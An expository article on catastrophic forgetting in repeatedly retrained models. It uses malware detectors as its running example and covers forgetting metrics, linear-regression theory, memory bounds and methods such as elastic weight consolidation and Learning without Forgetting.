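# Catastrophic forgetting when deployed models are repeatedly retrained

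## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large loss of earlier abilities when it trains on new data. For example, an image classifier that can tell cats from dogs may lose that ability after training for a while only on cows and horses. Researchers have known of the effect, also called catastrophic interference, since the late 1980s. They first saw it in small networks, but it also affects modern deep networks.

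Catastrophic forgetting becomes a practical problem when an organisation keeps retraining a model that is already in use. An *update* is one round of retraining, which produces the next version of the model. A *task* is one batch in the sequence of training data, such as a month of malware (malicious software) or the output of one deepfake generator. Malware scanners need frequent updates because attackers keep altering their programs, but old malware does not go away. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that a small number of Android malware families dominate for years and keep producing variants. A scanner that stops recognising last year's malware has therefore lost an ability it still needs, and an attacker who notices can go back to the old tactic.

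### Weights and the 1989 experiment

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and passes a simple function of the total to the next layer. The values of the weights hold what the network has learned.

Training usually begins with random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and computes a *loss*, a number that grows with the error. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction:

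new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The program repeats this step many times. The loss covers only the examples in the current training data. If the old examples are absent, mistakes on them don't add to the loss, and steps that reduce the loss on the new examples often increase it on the old ones.

A neural network can lose old abilities when it learns new ones because the same weights serve many abilities. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen, who described the effect in 1989, used a network with 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, so all the arithmetic the network could do depended on 2,600 connection weights. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, attributes both the strength and the weakness of such networks to this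 sharing. It lets them generalise to new inputs and cope with damaged ones, but it also exposes everything they have learned to each new change in the weights.

McCloskey and Cohen first trained their network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two and kept testing it on the ones. French reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, its memory of the first list collapsed, which is why this kind of forgetting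 is called "catastrophic".

The same network learned all the sums when the ones, twos and the rest were mixed together in random order, so the forgetting was not caused by a lack of capacity. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found rapid forgetting in a different task, in which networks studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. With more learning, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also either declined or fluctuated.

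Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, replicated the arithmetic network without the sums that the two sets had in common and saw the same collapse. Of 16 ones sums, the network got an average of 8.6 right after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They then trained it on the ones again, together with the threes, which were new. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five, and over the first 25 passes the network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Some trace of the old sums had survived in the weights even though the answers were wrong. French cautions that later work found deeper forgetting, without such quick recovery. The depth of forgetting mainly affects how much retraining a malware detector needs, because until it is retrained, the malicious files it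 has forgotten get through in either case.

### Ways to update a deployed model

Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting, but it also stops the model from learning anything new. A model must be stable enough to keep old abilities and plastic enough to acquire new ones, a conflict researchers call the stability–plasticity trade-off. Methods for updating a deployed model differ in how they balance the two and in how much old data they need.

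*Naive updating* trains the current model only on the new data, so it needs no archive of old data but does nothing to protect old abilities. McCloskey and Cohen trained their network this way. Researchers label it "none", "naive" or "fine-tuning" and use it as the baseline that other methods have to beat.

*Cumulative retraining* uses all the data gathered so far; papers call it "joint", "accumulated" or "full retraining". It needs the complete archive with correct labels. Training can continue from the current weights, which saves computation, or start again from random ones. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), continuing from the current weights often gives unsatisfactory results, and industry practitioners tend to retrain from scratch periodically despite the expense. Loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn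 new things after long training, may partly explain the unsatisfactory results.

For malware, Ghiani and colleagues argue that cumulative retraining soon becomes infeasible. They cite the AV-TEST Institute, which observes about 450,000 new malware samples a day (some 160 million a year), and the scanning service VirusTotal, which processes more than a million files a day. These figures show how fast an archive would grow, but not what training on it would cost or how much accuracy a vendor would lose by training on a subset.

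*Continual learning* means training on data that arrives in sequence while trying to keep what the model learned before, usually with little or no access to the old data. What an organisation must store depends on the method:

- *Replay* mixes old examples into each update. It needs a *replay buffer*, a limited store of such examples, or a second model that can generate imitations of them.
- *Regularization* adds a penalty to the training objective that discourages changes likely to harm old abilities. In its commonest form it needs a copy of the old weights and an estimate of how much each one mattered, and no old examples, which helps where privacy rules forbid keeping them.
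- *Distillation* trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, here usually its own earlier version. It needs that earlier version and a set of inputs on which to compare the two.

### Three kinds of sequence

How badly naive updating fails depends on what changes between tasks and what the model must infer. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) groups the possibilities into three scenarios.

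In *task-incremental learning*, the model always receives a task label with each input. For example, a malware scanner could read the file type first, then use one output layer for Android apps and another for Windows programs. The developer could avoid forgetting by training a separate network for each file type. Ghiani and colleagues exclude this scenario from their malware study as unrealistic, because every file that arrives for scanning would need a task label.

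In *domain-incremental learning*, the problem stays the same but the kind of input changes. One example is a scanner that classifies software as malicious or benign year after year, as both malware and ordinary software evolve. Another is a deepfake detector that has to handle output from one new generator after another.

In *class-incremental learning*, new categories arrive over time and the model must tell all of them apart. For example, a tool that identifies malware families must learn new families and distinguish them from old ones that may no longer be in its training data.

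To compare the scenarios, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias split a standard collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained a small network on them in sequence. In the task-incremental version, the network was given the pair each digit came from and chose between the two. In the domain-incremental version, it classified each digit as the first or second of its pair, without being given the pair. In the class-incremental version, it chose among all ten digits. Final accuracy, averaged over the five tasks, was as follows.

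| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| All tasks together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

The 19.9% is almost exactly what a network would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten digits. The 60.1% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Malware detectors should usually do better than this under naive updating, because one month's malware resembles the previous month's far more than a 2 resembles a 7. The digit experiment is therefore good evidence of which scenarios are harder, but it is a poor guide to how much a deployed detector will forget.

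### Measuring the loss

Suppose a detector faces three evasion tactics, A, B and C, which appear one after another. Its owner updates it once for each tactic, then tests it on a fixed set of malicious cases for every tactic seen so far. The invented numbers below show the share of cases the detector catches.

| | Tactic A | Tactic B | Tactic C | Average accuracy | Mean forgetting | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
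| After update 1 | 95% | – | – | 95% | – | 95% |
| After update 2 | 80% | 94% | – | 87% | 15 points | 80% |
| After update 3 | 62% | 85% | 95% | 80.7% | 21 points | 62% |

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines both measures. *Average accuracy* after an update is the mean accuracy over all tasks so far, here (62 + 85 + 95) / 3 = 80.7%. *Forgetting* on an earlier task is the best accuracy that any previous version reached on it, minus the current accuracy. This is 95 − 62 = 33 points for tactic A and 94 − 85 = 9 points for tactic B, so mean forgetting over the earlier tasks is 21 points. Tactic C does not count yet because the detector has only just learned it.

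Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting against the best previous version of the model instead of the version that first learned the task. The choice matters when later training temporarily improves accuracy on that task. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks rises from 70% to 80%, then falls to 60% and 50%. Forgetting is 30 points by their measure, but it would be 20 if measured from the initial 70%.

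Average accuracy can be misleading on its own. As van de Ven and colleagues note in their 2024 chapter, a model that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a model that still scores 100% on the old task but never learned the new one. The average also gives every task equal weight, which is fair only if cases of each kind are about equally common and errors on them are about equally harmful. In the example, an attacker who returns to tactic A gets past the detector 38% of the time after the third update, up from 5% after the first. Because attackers choose their tactics, the worst-case accuracy of 62% is more useful than the average for judging such a detector. An owner who tested each version only on the newest tactic would have seen accuracies of 95%, 94% and 95%, and missed the decline on tactic A.

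These figures should be reported with the false alarm rate and intransigence. The false alarm rate is needed because a detector that flags everything catches all three tactics. Intransigence is Chaudhry and colleagues' term for the failure to learn the new task. It is the accuracy on the newest task of a model trained on all the data, minus that of the updated model. For example, if cumulative retraining would have caught 97% of tactic C, intransigence after update 3 is 2 points. A method can keep forgetting low by failing to learn the new task well, so neither measure is enough to judge it on its own.

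All these measures are averages over many cases. A *negative flip* is a single case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of such cases in a test set. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the measure for image classifiers. Positive flips run the other way, from wrong to right, and the two are tied to accuracy by simple bookkeeping:

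fall in accuracy from one version to the next = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

Ghiani and colleagues show that the left-hand side is the forgetting on a task when the previous version was also the best so far on that task. Between updates 2 and 3, the invented detector's catch rate on tactic A falls by 18 points. With 100 test cases, the accuracy table doesn't show whether this drop comes from 18 negative flips and no positive ones or, for example, from 38 negative flips and 20 positive ones. The second case would occur if the new version caught all 20 cases the old one missed but missed 38 that the old one caught.

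Negative flips can therefore occur without forgetting, even under cumulative retraining from scratch. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would cause about 5.2% negative flips if flips in the two directions are equally common. Replacing a much older classifier with a far more accurate one still produced about 3% negative flips. In the Android study, up to 3–6% of malware flipped from caught to missed after updates with continual-learning methods, and such flips expose customers to files their scanner used to block, even if it has improved overall.

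### Forgetting and concept drift

A detector can also become less accurate without being changed, because the world changes around it. This is called *concept drift*. *OML-AD* (2024), a paper on detecting anomalies in data over time, distinguishes "real" drift, where the right answer for a given input changes, from "virtual" drift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Malware drifts as attackers modify existing programs and release new families.

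A deployed model's detection rate can fall because of drift, which is the reason for updating the model, or because of forgetting, which is a possible side effect of the update. A tester can measure drift by running an unchanged model on newer and newer data, and forgetting by running successive versions of the model on the same old data. The fall from 95% to 62% on tactic A is forgetting because the test cases stayed the same. If the owner had collected fresh examples of tactic A each time, some of the fall might have come from changes that attackers made to the tactic.

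*ADAPT* (2025), a study of drift in malware detection, includes a check of this second kind. It tested the models from the last monthly retraining round on the first year of test data and compared them with the models that had been current at the time. On Drebin, a collection of Android apps, both a neural network and a method based on decision trees had become worse at the old data. On APIGraph, another collection, the decision-tree method had also become worse, mainly because it now missed more malware, but the final neural network did better on the first year's apps than the earlier networks had.

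## What the mathematics of sequential training shows

The mixed results of the *ADAPT* check show that retraining does not always damage old abilities. Mathematical analysis can explain when damage occurs in models simple enough to solve exactly. It also establishes limits on what any updating method can guarantee.

### Curvature around an old solution

Suppose training on task A has ended at weights where the loss on A is at a minimum. An update for task B then changes the weights by Δ, a list with one entry per weight. A Taylor expansion approximates the effect on the old task:

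loss on A after the update ≈ loss on A before + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient g is zero at a minimum, so the middle term disappears and the damage is about ½ΔᵀHΔ. The Hessian matrix H measures the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses this approximation to link forgetting to the curvature at the old solution and the size of the weight change.

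Forgetting depends on the direction of the weight change as much as on its size. Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss on task A depends only on the first, equalling the square of that weight's distance from its best value. Moving the first weight 0.5 away from its best value raises the loss by 0.25, while moving the second by 0.5 doesn't change it. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, in which the loss barely changes. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) shows that, where the approximation is accurate and each task ends at a minimum, updates must follow flat directions to avoid forgetting. But those directions may not contain a good solution to the new task.

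Elastic weight consolidation, a regularization method covered in the next section, applies this idea by penalising changes to weights with high estimated curvature. Another option is to find a flatter solution to begin with. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same formula to pretraining, but notes that developers don't yet know which direction later fine-tuning will take. Curvature at the old solution therefore only partly predicts forgetting. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) held the first task fixed and found that forgetting still varied significantly with the choice of second task.

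Damage can also build up over several updates. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) extends the expansion to a sequence. If earlier updates have moved the weights by D, the next update, Δ, adds ½ΔᵀHΔ + DᵀHΔ to the old loss. Two equal steps in a direction where the old loss curves therefore do four times the damage of one, but a second step that reverses the first undoes the damage. An owner who compares each version only with its predecessor could accept a series of small increases in the old loss that add up to a large one. The approximation is reliable only for small changes to the weights, because its error grows with the cube of the distance moved.

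### Two tasks with one example each

In a linear model the loss is quadratic, so the curvature formula is exact. Suppose the model has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 1. Task B has one example, with input (cos φ, sin φ) and target 0, so φ is the angle between the two inputs. Training starts from zero weights and fits each task exactly. Many pairs of weights fit a single example, and gradient descent ends at the pair closest to its starting point.

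1. Fitting A gives the weights (1, 0).
2. On B, these weights give cos φ instead of 0. The smallest correction is to subtract cos φ × (cos φ, sin φ), which gives (sin²φ, −sin φ cos φ).
3. On A, the output is now sin²φ instead of 1. The error is cos²φ, and the squared error is cos⁴φ.

After training on B, the squared error on A is zero at 90°, because the weights that fit A already give 0 on B and need no correction. At 45° the error is 0.25, even though the weights (1, −cos φ / sin φ) solve both tasks at any angle above zero. Training on B doesn't reach these weights because it stops at the weights that fit B and are nearest to where it started.

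Repeating the tasks reduces the error on A. Fitting A again gives (1, −sin φ cos φ), and fitting B again then leaves a squared error of cos⁸φ on A, or 0.0625 at 45°. Each further pass through both tasks multiplies this error by cos⁴φ.

### Similar tasks and gradual change

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed the same procedure for any number of tasks, examples and weights. They assume that the model has more weights than any one task needs, that training fits each task perfectly, and that some choice of weights solves all the tasks. They also bound the size of the data and limit the length of this shared solution to at most 1. Each update then projects the current weights onto the set of solutions to the new task. This never moves the weights further from the shared solution, but it can raise the error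 on an old task.

Evron and colleagues assume a bound on the length of the shared solution, which changes the effect of similarity. In the worked example, this length is 1/sin φ, which grows without limit as the inputs become more alike, because nearly identical inputs then have different targets. This happens when, for example, a new benign app closely resembles old malware. The bound excludes such cases. For one example per task, their result implies a worst-case squared error on A of (cos²φ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin²φ after n passes.

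| Angle between inputs | Worked example, 1 pass | Worked example, 10 passes | Worst case under the bound, 1 pass | Worst case under the bound, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.063 | <0.001 | 0.188 | <0.001 |
| 45° | 0.250 | <0.001 | 0.250 | <0.001 |
| 30° | 0.563 | 0.003 | 0.188 | 0.001 |
| 10° | 0.941 | 0.542 | 0.029 | 0.017 |

Under the bound, forgetting after one pass is greatest for tasks of intermediate similarity, at an angle of 45° between them. The worst angle shrinks to 30° after two passes and about 13° after ten, because nearly aligned tasks cause little forgetting at first but each pass corrects little of it.

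Whether similar tasks cause less forgetting also depends on the model's spare capacity. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) studied two linear tasks, the second a randomly rotated version of the first. When the model had far more weights than it needed to fit the data, forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity, but when it had barely enough, forgetting fell steadily as similarity rose.

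A series of small changes between tasks can cause more forgetting than one abrupt change. Suppose the weights (0, 1) solve every task, and the first task has input (1, 0) and target 0. If the next task's input is at 90° to the first, fitting it causes no forgetting. If the input instead reaches 90° in ten steps of 9°, with an exact fit at each step, the squared error on the first task rises to 0.78. Each small correction barely reduces the weights' distance from the shared solution, but it turns the remaining error towards the first task's input direction. Evron and colleagues use this effect to prove that, when a model sees each task only once, average forgetting can come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1.

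The construction is designed to cause forgetting, whereas consecutive months of real malware share families and features that would refresh old abilities. Still, the construction shows that gradual change does not guarantee protection from forgetting, even when a single model could solve every task.

### Repetition, random order and chosen order

In this branch of theory, forgetting is "catastrophic" only if worst-case forgetting does not shrink towards zero as training continues. Repeating a fixed cycle of tasks prevents catastrophic forgetting by that standard. Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting is at most T²/√k after a total of k updates on T tasks, provided there are at least three tasks and more than T full cycles. With 10 tasks, this bound falls below 0.1 only after a million updates. The bound covers the worst case, and forgetting should be far lower for most collections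 of tasks.

Drawing tasks at random also reduces forgetting. The 2022 paper's bound for random order grows with the number of weights, so it is of little use for a network with millions of them. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed that dependence by showing that fitting one linear task exactly is equivalent to taking one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. Their bound after k updates is proportional to 1/k^(1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many updates. They also proved that random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences even if no task repeats.

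Later work improved the rate to 1/k, the best possible. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) reached it by combining random order with regularization. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, proved a result that gives the same rate for naive updating. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof with an explicit constant. If the data and the shared solution both have size at most 1, the expected loss on past tasks is at most 10/k, or 0.01 after 1,000 tasks.

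Malware reaches deployed detectors in the order in which attackers release it, so the detectors' training tasks do not come in random order. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines rules that choose each next task by how far the current weights are from solving it. In a single pass, training in such an order can cause catastrophic forgetting on tasks for which a random order would not. If tasks can repeat, forgetting shrinks again. An attacker who keeps switching to whatever the current detector handles worst would produce a sequence closer to this greedy order than to a random one. The guarantees for random order therefore shouldn't reassure the detector's owner, though it would help if old attacks kept returning in the training data.

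*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) extends the results on repetition and random order from predicting numbers to separating two classes. These results do not hold for all nonlinear models. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) constructed a counterexample with four adjustable weights and two tasks of one example each. The model computes (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂, and both examples, with inputs of roughly (0.11, 1) and (0.11, −1), belong to the positive class.

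A solution to both tasks must rely on the small first coordinate, which the examples share. But when training starts from zero weights, the smallest change that fixes either example uses the large second coordinate, and that change makes the other example wrong. Repeating the tasks moves the model back and forth, and it always misclassifies at least one of the two examples. The same paper proves that a broad class of smooth deep networks does converge if training starts close enough to a joint solution. This may favour large pretrained models, which often do fairly well on new tasks before fine-tuning. The proof assumes very weak regularization and an exact fit to every task, and it doesn't show an owner how to check whether a particular model starts close enough.

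### Limits on memory and computation

The results above are for training without any record of old data. Two other papers analyze what a learner must keep to guarantee that it forgets nothing.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, give each task a pass-or-fail test, such as an average error below a chosen threshold. Each task therefore has a set of possible model weights that pass its test. They call a method "optimal" if, for every sequence of tasks that the problem allows, the weights it produces after each task lie in the overlap of all the sets so far.

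They prove that such a method needs what they call perfect memory, meaning it must be able to reconstruct at least one representative of every distinct kind of solution that past tasks have not ruled out. The proof assumes that future tasks could single out any one of those kinds. In the two-task example, every pair of weights with w₁ = 1 solves A, but a learner that keeps only the weights (1, 0) cannot tell which changes are safe when B arrives. Storing A's single example is enough to describe the whole set of solutions. Perfect memory therefore does not always require storing all past data. For exact linear regression with d weights, d well-chosen examples are enough to describe every solution that past tasks allow.

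Knoblauch and colleagues use the theorem to explain why replay had beaten regularization in experiments. They reason that stored examples approximate the old solution sets more faithfully than a penalty does. This is plausible, but the theorem covers only perfect retention over a wide range of tasks. It does not show how much accuracy a detector would lose with a small replay buffer, or that replay must outperform regularization on a particular problem.

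The same paper argues that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The argument assumes that the solution sets can take a wide range of shapes, including all polytopes (shapes with flat sides), and the paper gives a linear model with an error limit as a simple example. But if the learner has kept all the data, finding suitable weights for that model is a linear programming problem, which efficient algorithms can solve. The example therefore doesn't show that cumulative retraining is intractable. Even when a problem is NP-hard, good approximate solutions may be easy to find, and Knoblauch and colleagues raise the possibility of approximate methods with guarantees.

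Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, measure memory in bits. Their learner sees k tasks in sequence, may draw unlimited examples from the current one, and must finish with an error of at most ε on every task, with 99% probability. They assume that a single rule from a known class classifies all the tasks perfectly. The complexity of the class is d (its VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is), and each input takes b bits to store. For some classes, any learner that sees the tasks once needs memory of at least the order of

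k × d × b / ε

In the worst case, the memory required grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, it matches the memory needed to store enough examples to learn each task afresh, so no other summary of past tasks would need much less memory.

Revisiting the tasks reduces the memory a learner must carry from one task to the next. With c passes over the tasks, Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the factor k/ε with (k/ε)^(2/c), apart from smaller factors. For 100 tasks and an error limit of 1%, k/ε is 10,000, and eight passes reduce it to 10. The old data must still be stored so that the learner can revisit it, so the archive does not get smaller.

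The lower bound uses a class of rules built to be hard, in which the tasks share little that a learner could exploit. Successive months of malware or successive deepfake generators may have much more in common. A memory requirement that grows in proportion to the number of tasks can also be affordable, because disk space is cheap. The bound matters most where privacy rules or licences force an owner to delete old examples, since no method can then guarantee full retention on every possible sequence of tasks.

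### Forgetting in generative models

Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, produce outputs according to a probability distribution. Developers adjust that distribution in post-training, the stage after a model's initial large-scale training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models forgetting with two clusters of outputs, one for old behaviour and one for new. The target is a mixture in which old behaviour has share α, while its share in the model's own mixture is β. In the simplest case, the model already represents both clusters perfectly and only has to learn β.

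The analysis uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order in which the two are compared. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied examples, minimises the "forward" KL, the divergence of the model from the data. If the data contain only new behaviour and the old and new clusters do not overlap, this divergence is log(1/(1 − β)), where β is the share of the model's outputs that are old behaviour. It is 0.69 when β is a half, 0.11 when β is a tenth, and zero when β is zero. Training therefore pushes the old share towards zero even though the model could represent both behaviours. The same result holds for overlapping clusters, as long as the two are not identical.

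Replay changes the outcome only if the old examples enter the training data. If they make up a tenth of the data, the best value of β is also a tenth.

The alternative is "reverse" KL, which compares the distributions in the opposite order and averages over the model's outputs. Minimising it is an idealised form of on-policy training, where a model learns from its own outputs, as in most reinforcement learning. With reverse KL, the best value of β is α, the desired share. The pull on an already correct old cluster is also small when the clusters are far apart. It shrinks roughly with e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the clusters' centres relative to their spread. This factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

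However, the comparison changes both the direction of the KL divergence and whether the training target includes the old behaviour. The reverse-KL target includes it, while the fine-tuning data leave it out. Forward KL also recovers the right share of old behaviour if old examples make up a fraction α of the data. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that training needs some source of old behaviour than that on-policy training is safe in itself. The paper's results for TTT-Discover, a recent method close to on-policy training, support this reading because the old behaviour can still vanish if the penalty for departing from the earlier model is too weak.

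Chance can cause a similar loss in practice. If old behaviour makes up 1% of a model's outputs, about half of all batches of 64 outputs will contain none of it, so those batches provide no direct evidence of what to preserve. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that suitably weighted replay can add old examples to the batches without changing the training objective.

The mathematical model has no prompts, so making new behaviour more likely makes old behaviour less likely. A real language model can give new answers to new prompts and keep its old answers to old ones, except where shared weights cause interference. The theorem on fine-tuning also describes the model that training would eventually reach, but developers usually stop much earlier. Experiments, covered in a later section, are needed to test whether the divergence between the old and new models predicts forgetting in real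 language models.

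## Experiments on protecting old weights and old outputs

An owner who has deleted the old training data can still use the previous model as a reference during the next update, either to penalize changes to its weights or to distill its outputs into the new model. Other methods freeze all the old weights and add new ones.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known weight penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They reasoned that many settings of a large network's weights solve the new task, so one of them probably lies close to the old solution. The method has three steps:

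1. Train on the old task and save the final weights, θ*.
2. Estimate the importance F of each weight to the old task. For each old example, the program computes how quickly the log-probability of each possible answer changes as the weight changes. It squares these rates and averages them, weighting each answer by the probability the model gives it. The average over all examples is the weight's Fisher information.
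3. Train on the new task, minimising

new loss + (λ/2) Σ F(θ − θ*)²

The sum runs over all weights, and λ sets how much retaining the old task matters relative to learning the new one. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher information approximates the curvature, so the penalty estimates the damage to the old task. EWC ignores interactions between weights to save computation. For example, if the old loss depends only on the sum of two weights, EWC penalises raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, even though this does no harm. Raising both by the same amount does twice the damage that the penalty predicts.

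Suppose a model has two weights, and the old loss is lowest at (1, 1). The weights' importances F are 10 and 0.1, so the old loss rises by ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]. The new loss is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), which is lowest at (0, 0). With λ = 1, EWC moves each weight to F/(1 + F).

| Update | Final weights | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | (0, 0) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty of 1 on both weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.26 | 0.25 |
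| EWC | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.08 | 0.42 |

In this table, the new loss is higher with EWC than with the equal penalty. Raising the equal penalty to about 1.83 makes the comparison fairer, because both methods then have a new loss of 0.42. At that setting, the equal penalty lets the old loss rise by 0.63, nearly eight times as much as with EWC. The example makes EWC look better than it would in a real network, where its penalty wouldn't match the old loss exactly.

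The owner must compute and save the importances before deleting the old data. After several updates, the owner can keep a separate penalty for each task or merge them into one. Separate penalties take more storage with every task. *SLE-FNO* notes that large importances make later tasks harder to learn.

*SLE-FNO* (2026) studies networks for physical simulation, but the problem is general. If every task gives a weight the same importance and the penalty strength λ is 1, the tenth task can move that weight only a tenth of the way to its new best value. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar decline for a simplified network of fixed size, where the share of new information that EWC lets in falls as a power of the number of tasks.

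Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. When they trained the network without a penalty, its performance on the first task fell quickly. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of that performance but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting and found that it slightly impairs new learning.

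A harder test used ten Atari games, which the network played in turn, returning to some several times. Each game added at most 1, the human level, to the total score, which stayed below 1 with naive updating. With EWC the network learned several games, although it scored less than ten separate networks would have. The network also had a few game-specific parameters, a buffer of past play for each game, and a component that identified the current game. The result therefore doesn't show that the penalty would be enough on its own.

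Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tested EWC's estimates of each weight's importance by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights rated unimportant lowered the score less than evenly spread noise, so the estimates were informative. But changes that should have had no effect according to the estimates also lowered the score, which suggests that EWC leaves some important weights unprotected.

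### Synaptic intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measured each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards. At each step, the program multiplies the change in a weight by the negative of its gradient to estimate how much that change reduced the loss. When the task ends, it adds up each weight's estimates and divides the total by the square of the weight's net change plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result sets the strength of a penalty, like EWC's, on later changes to that weight.

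In the two-weight example, suppose training on the old task moves both weights smoothly from 0 to 1. Moving the first weight lowers the old loss by 5, and moving the second lowers it by 0.05. Both weights moved a distance of 1, so synaptic intelligence's penalty is 5(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.05(θ₂ − 1)², the same as EWC's. The two methods differ in real networks, where curvature changes along the training path. Random variation between batches also tends to inflate synaptic intelligence's importance values.

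The owner must store the old weights and one importance value per weight, plus a running total during training. The method needs no extra pass over the old data, but the owner can't apply it to a finished model unless someone recorded the totals during its training.

In the original test on five pairs of digits, naive updating reduced accuracy on the first two pairs to chance, while synaptic intelligence lost little accuracy. Each pair had its own output layer, so the network never had to distinguish digits from different pairs. On ten shuffled-pixel tasks, which shared one output layer, the method performed about as well as EWC. Zenke and colleagues also trained a network on ten classes of photographs and then on five further sets of ten. Synaptic intelligence beat naive updating on every set except the last.

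### Learning without Forgetting

Small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in a model's outputs. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, therefore protected the outputs directly, using distillation:

1. Run each new example through the old model and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes.
2. Add output units for the new classes and train only their weights until they settle.
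3. Train the whole network to predict the new labels while also reproducing the recorded probabilities.

The distillation loss softens the probabilities so that less likely answers count for more. Li and Hoiem took the square root of each probability and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%.

The method needs the old model and the new data, but no old examples. Its weakness is that it constrains the outputs only on new inputs, which may contain little information about the old task. Li and Hoiem started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added one task at a time. The table gives the network's accuracy on ImageNet afterwards.

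| New task | Before the update | Naive updating | Learning without Forgetting | Training on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 57.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Bird species | 57.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

Distillation preserved nearly all the old accuracy when the model was retrained on everyday objects, which resemble much of ImageNet. It recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to naive updating when the model was retrained on digits, which look nothing like photographs.

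The second step, training the new output weights first, also matters. Without it, ImageNet accuracy after naive updating on birds would have been 42.5% instead of 50.9%. The step made much less difference to distillation, where accuracy would have been 53.5% instead of 54.7%.

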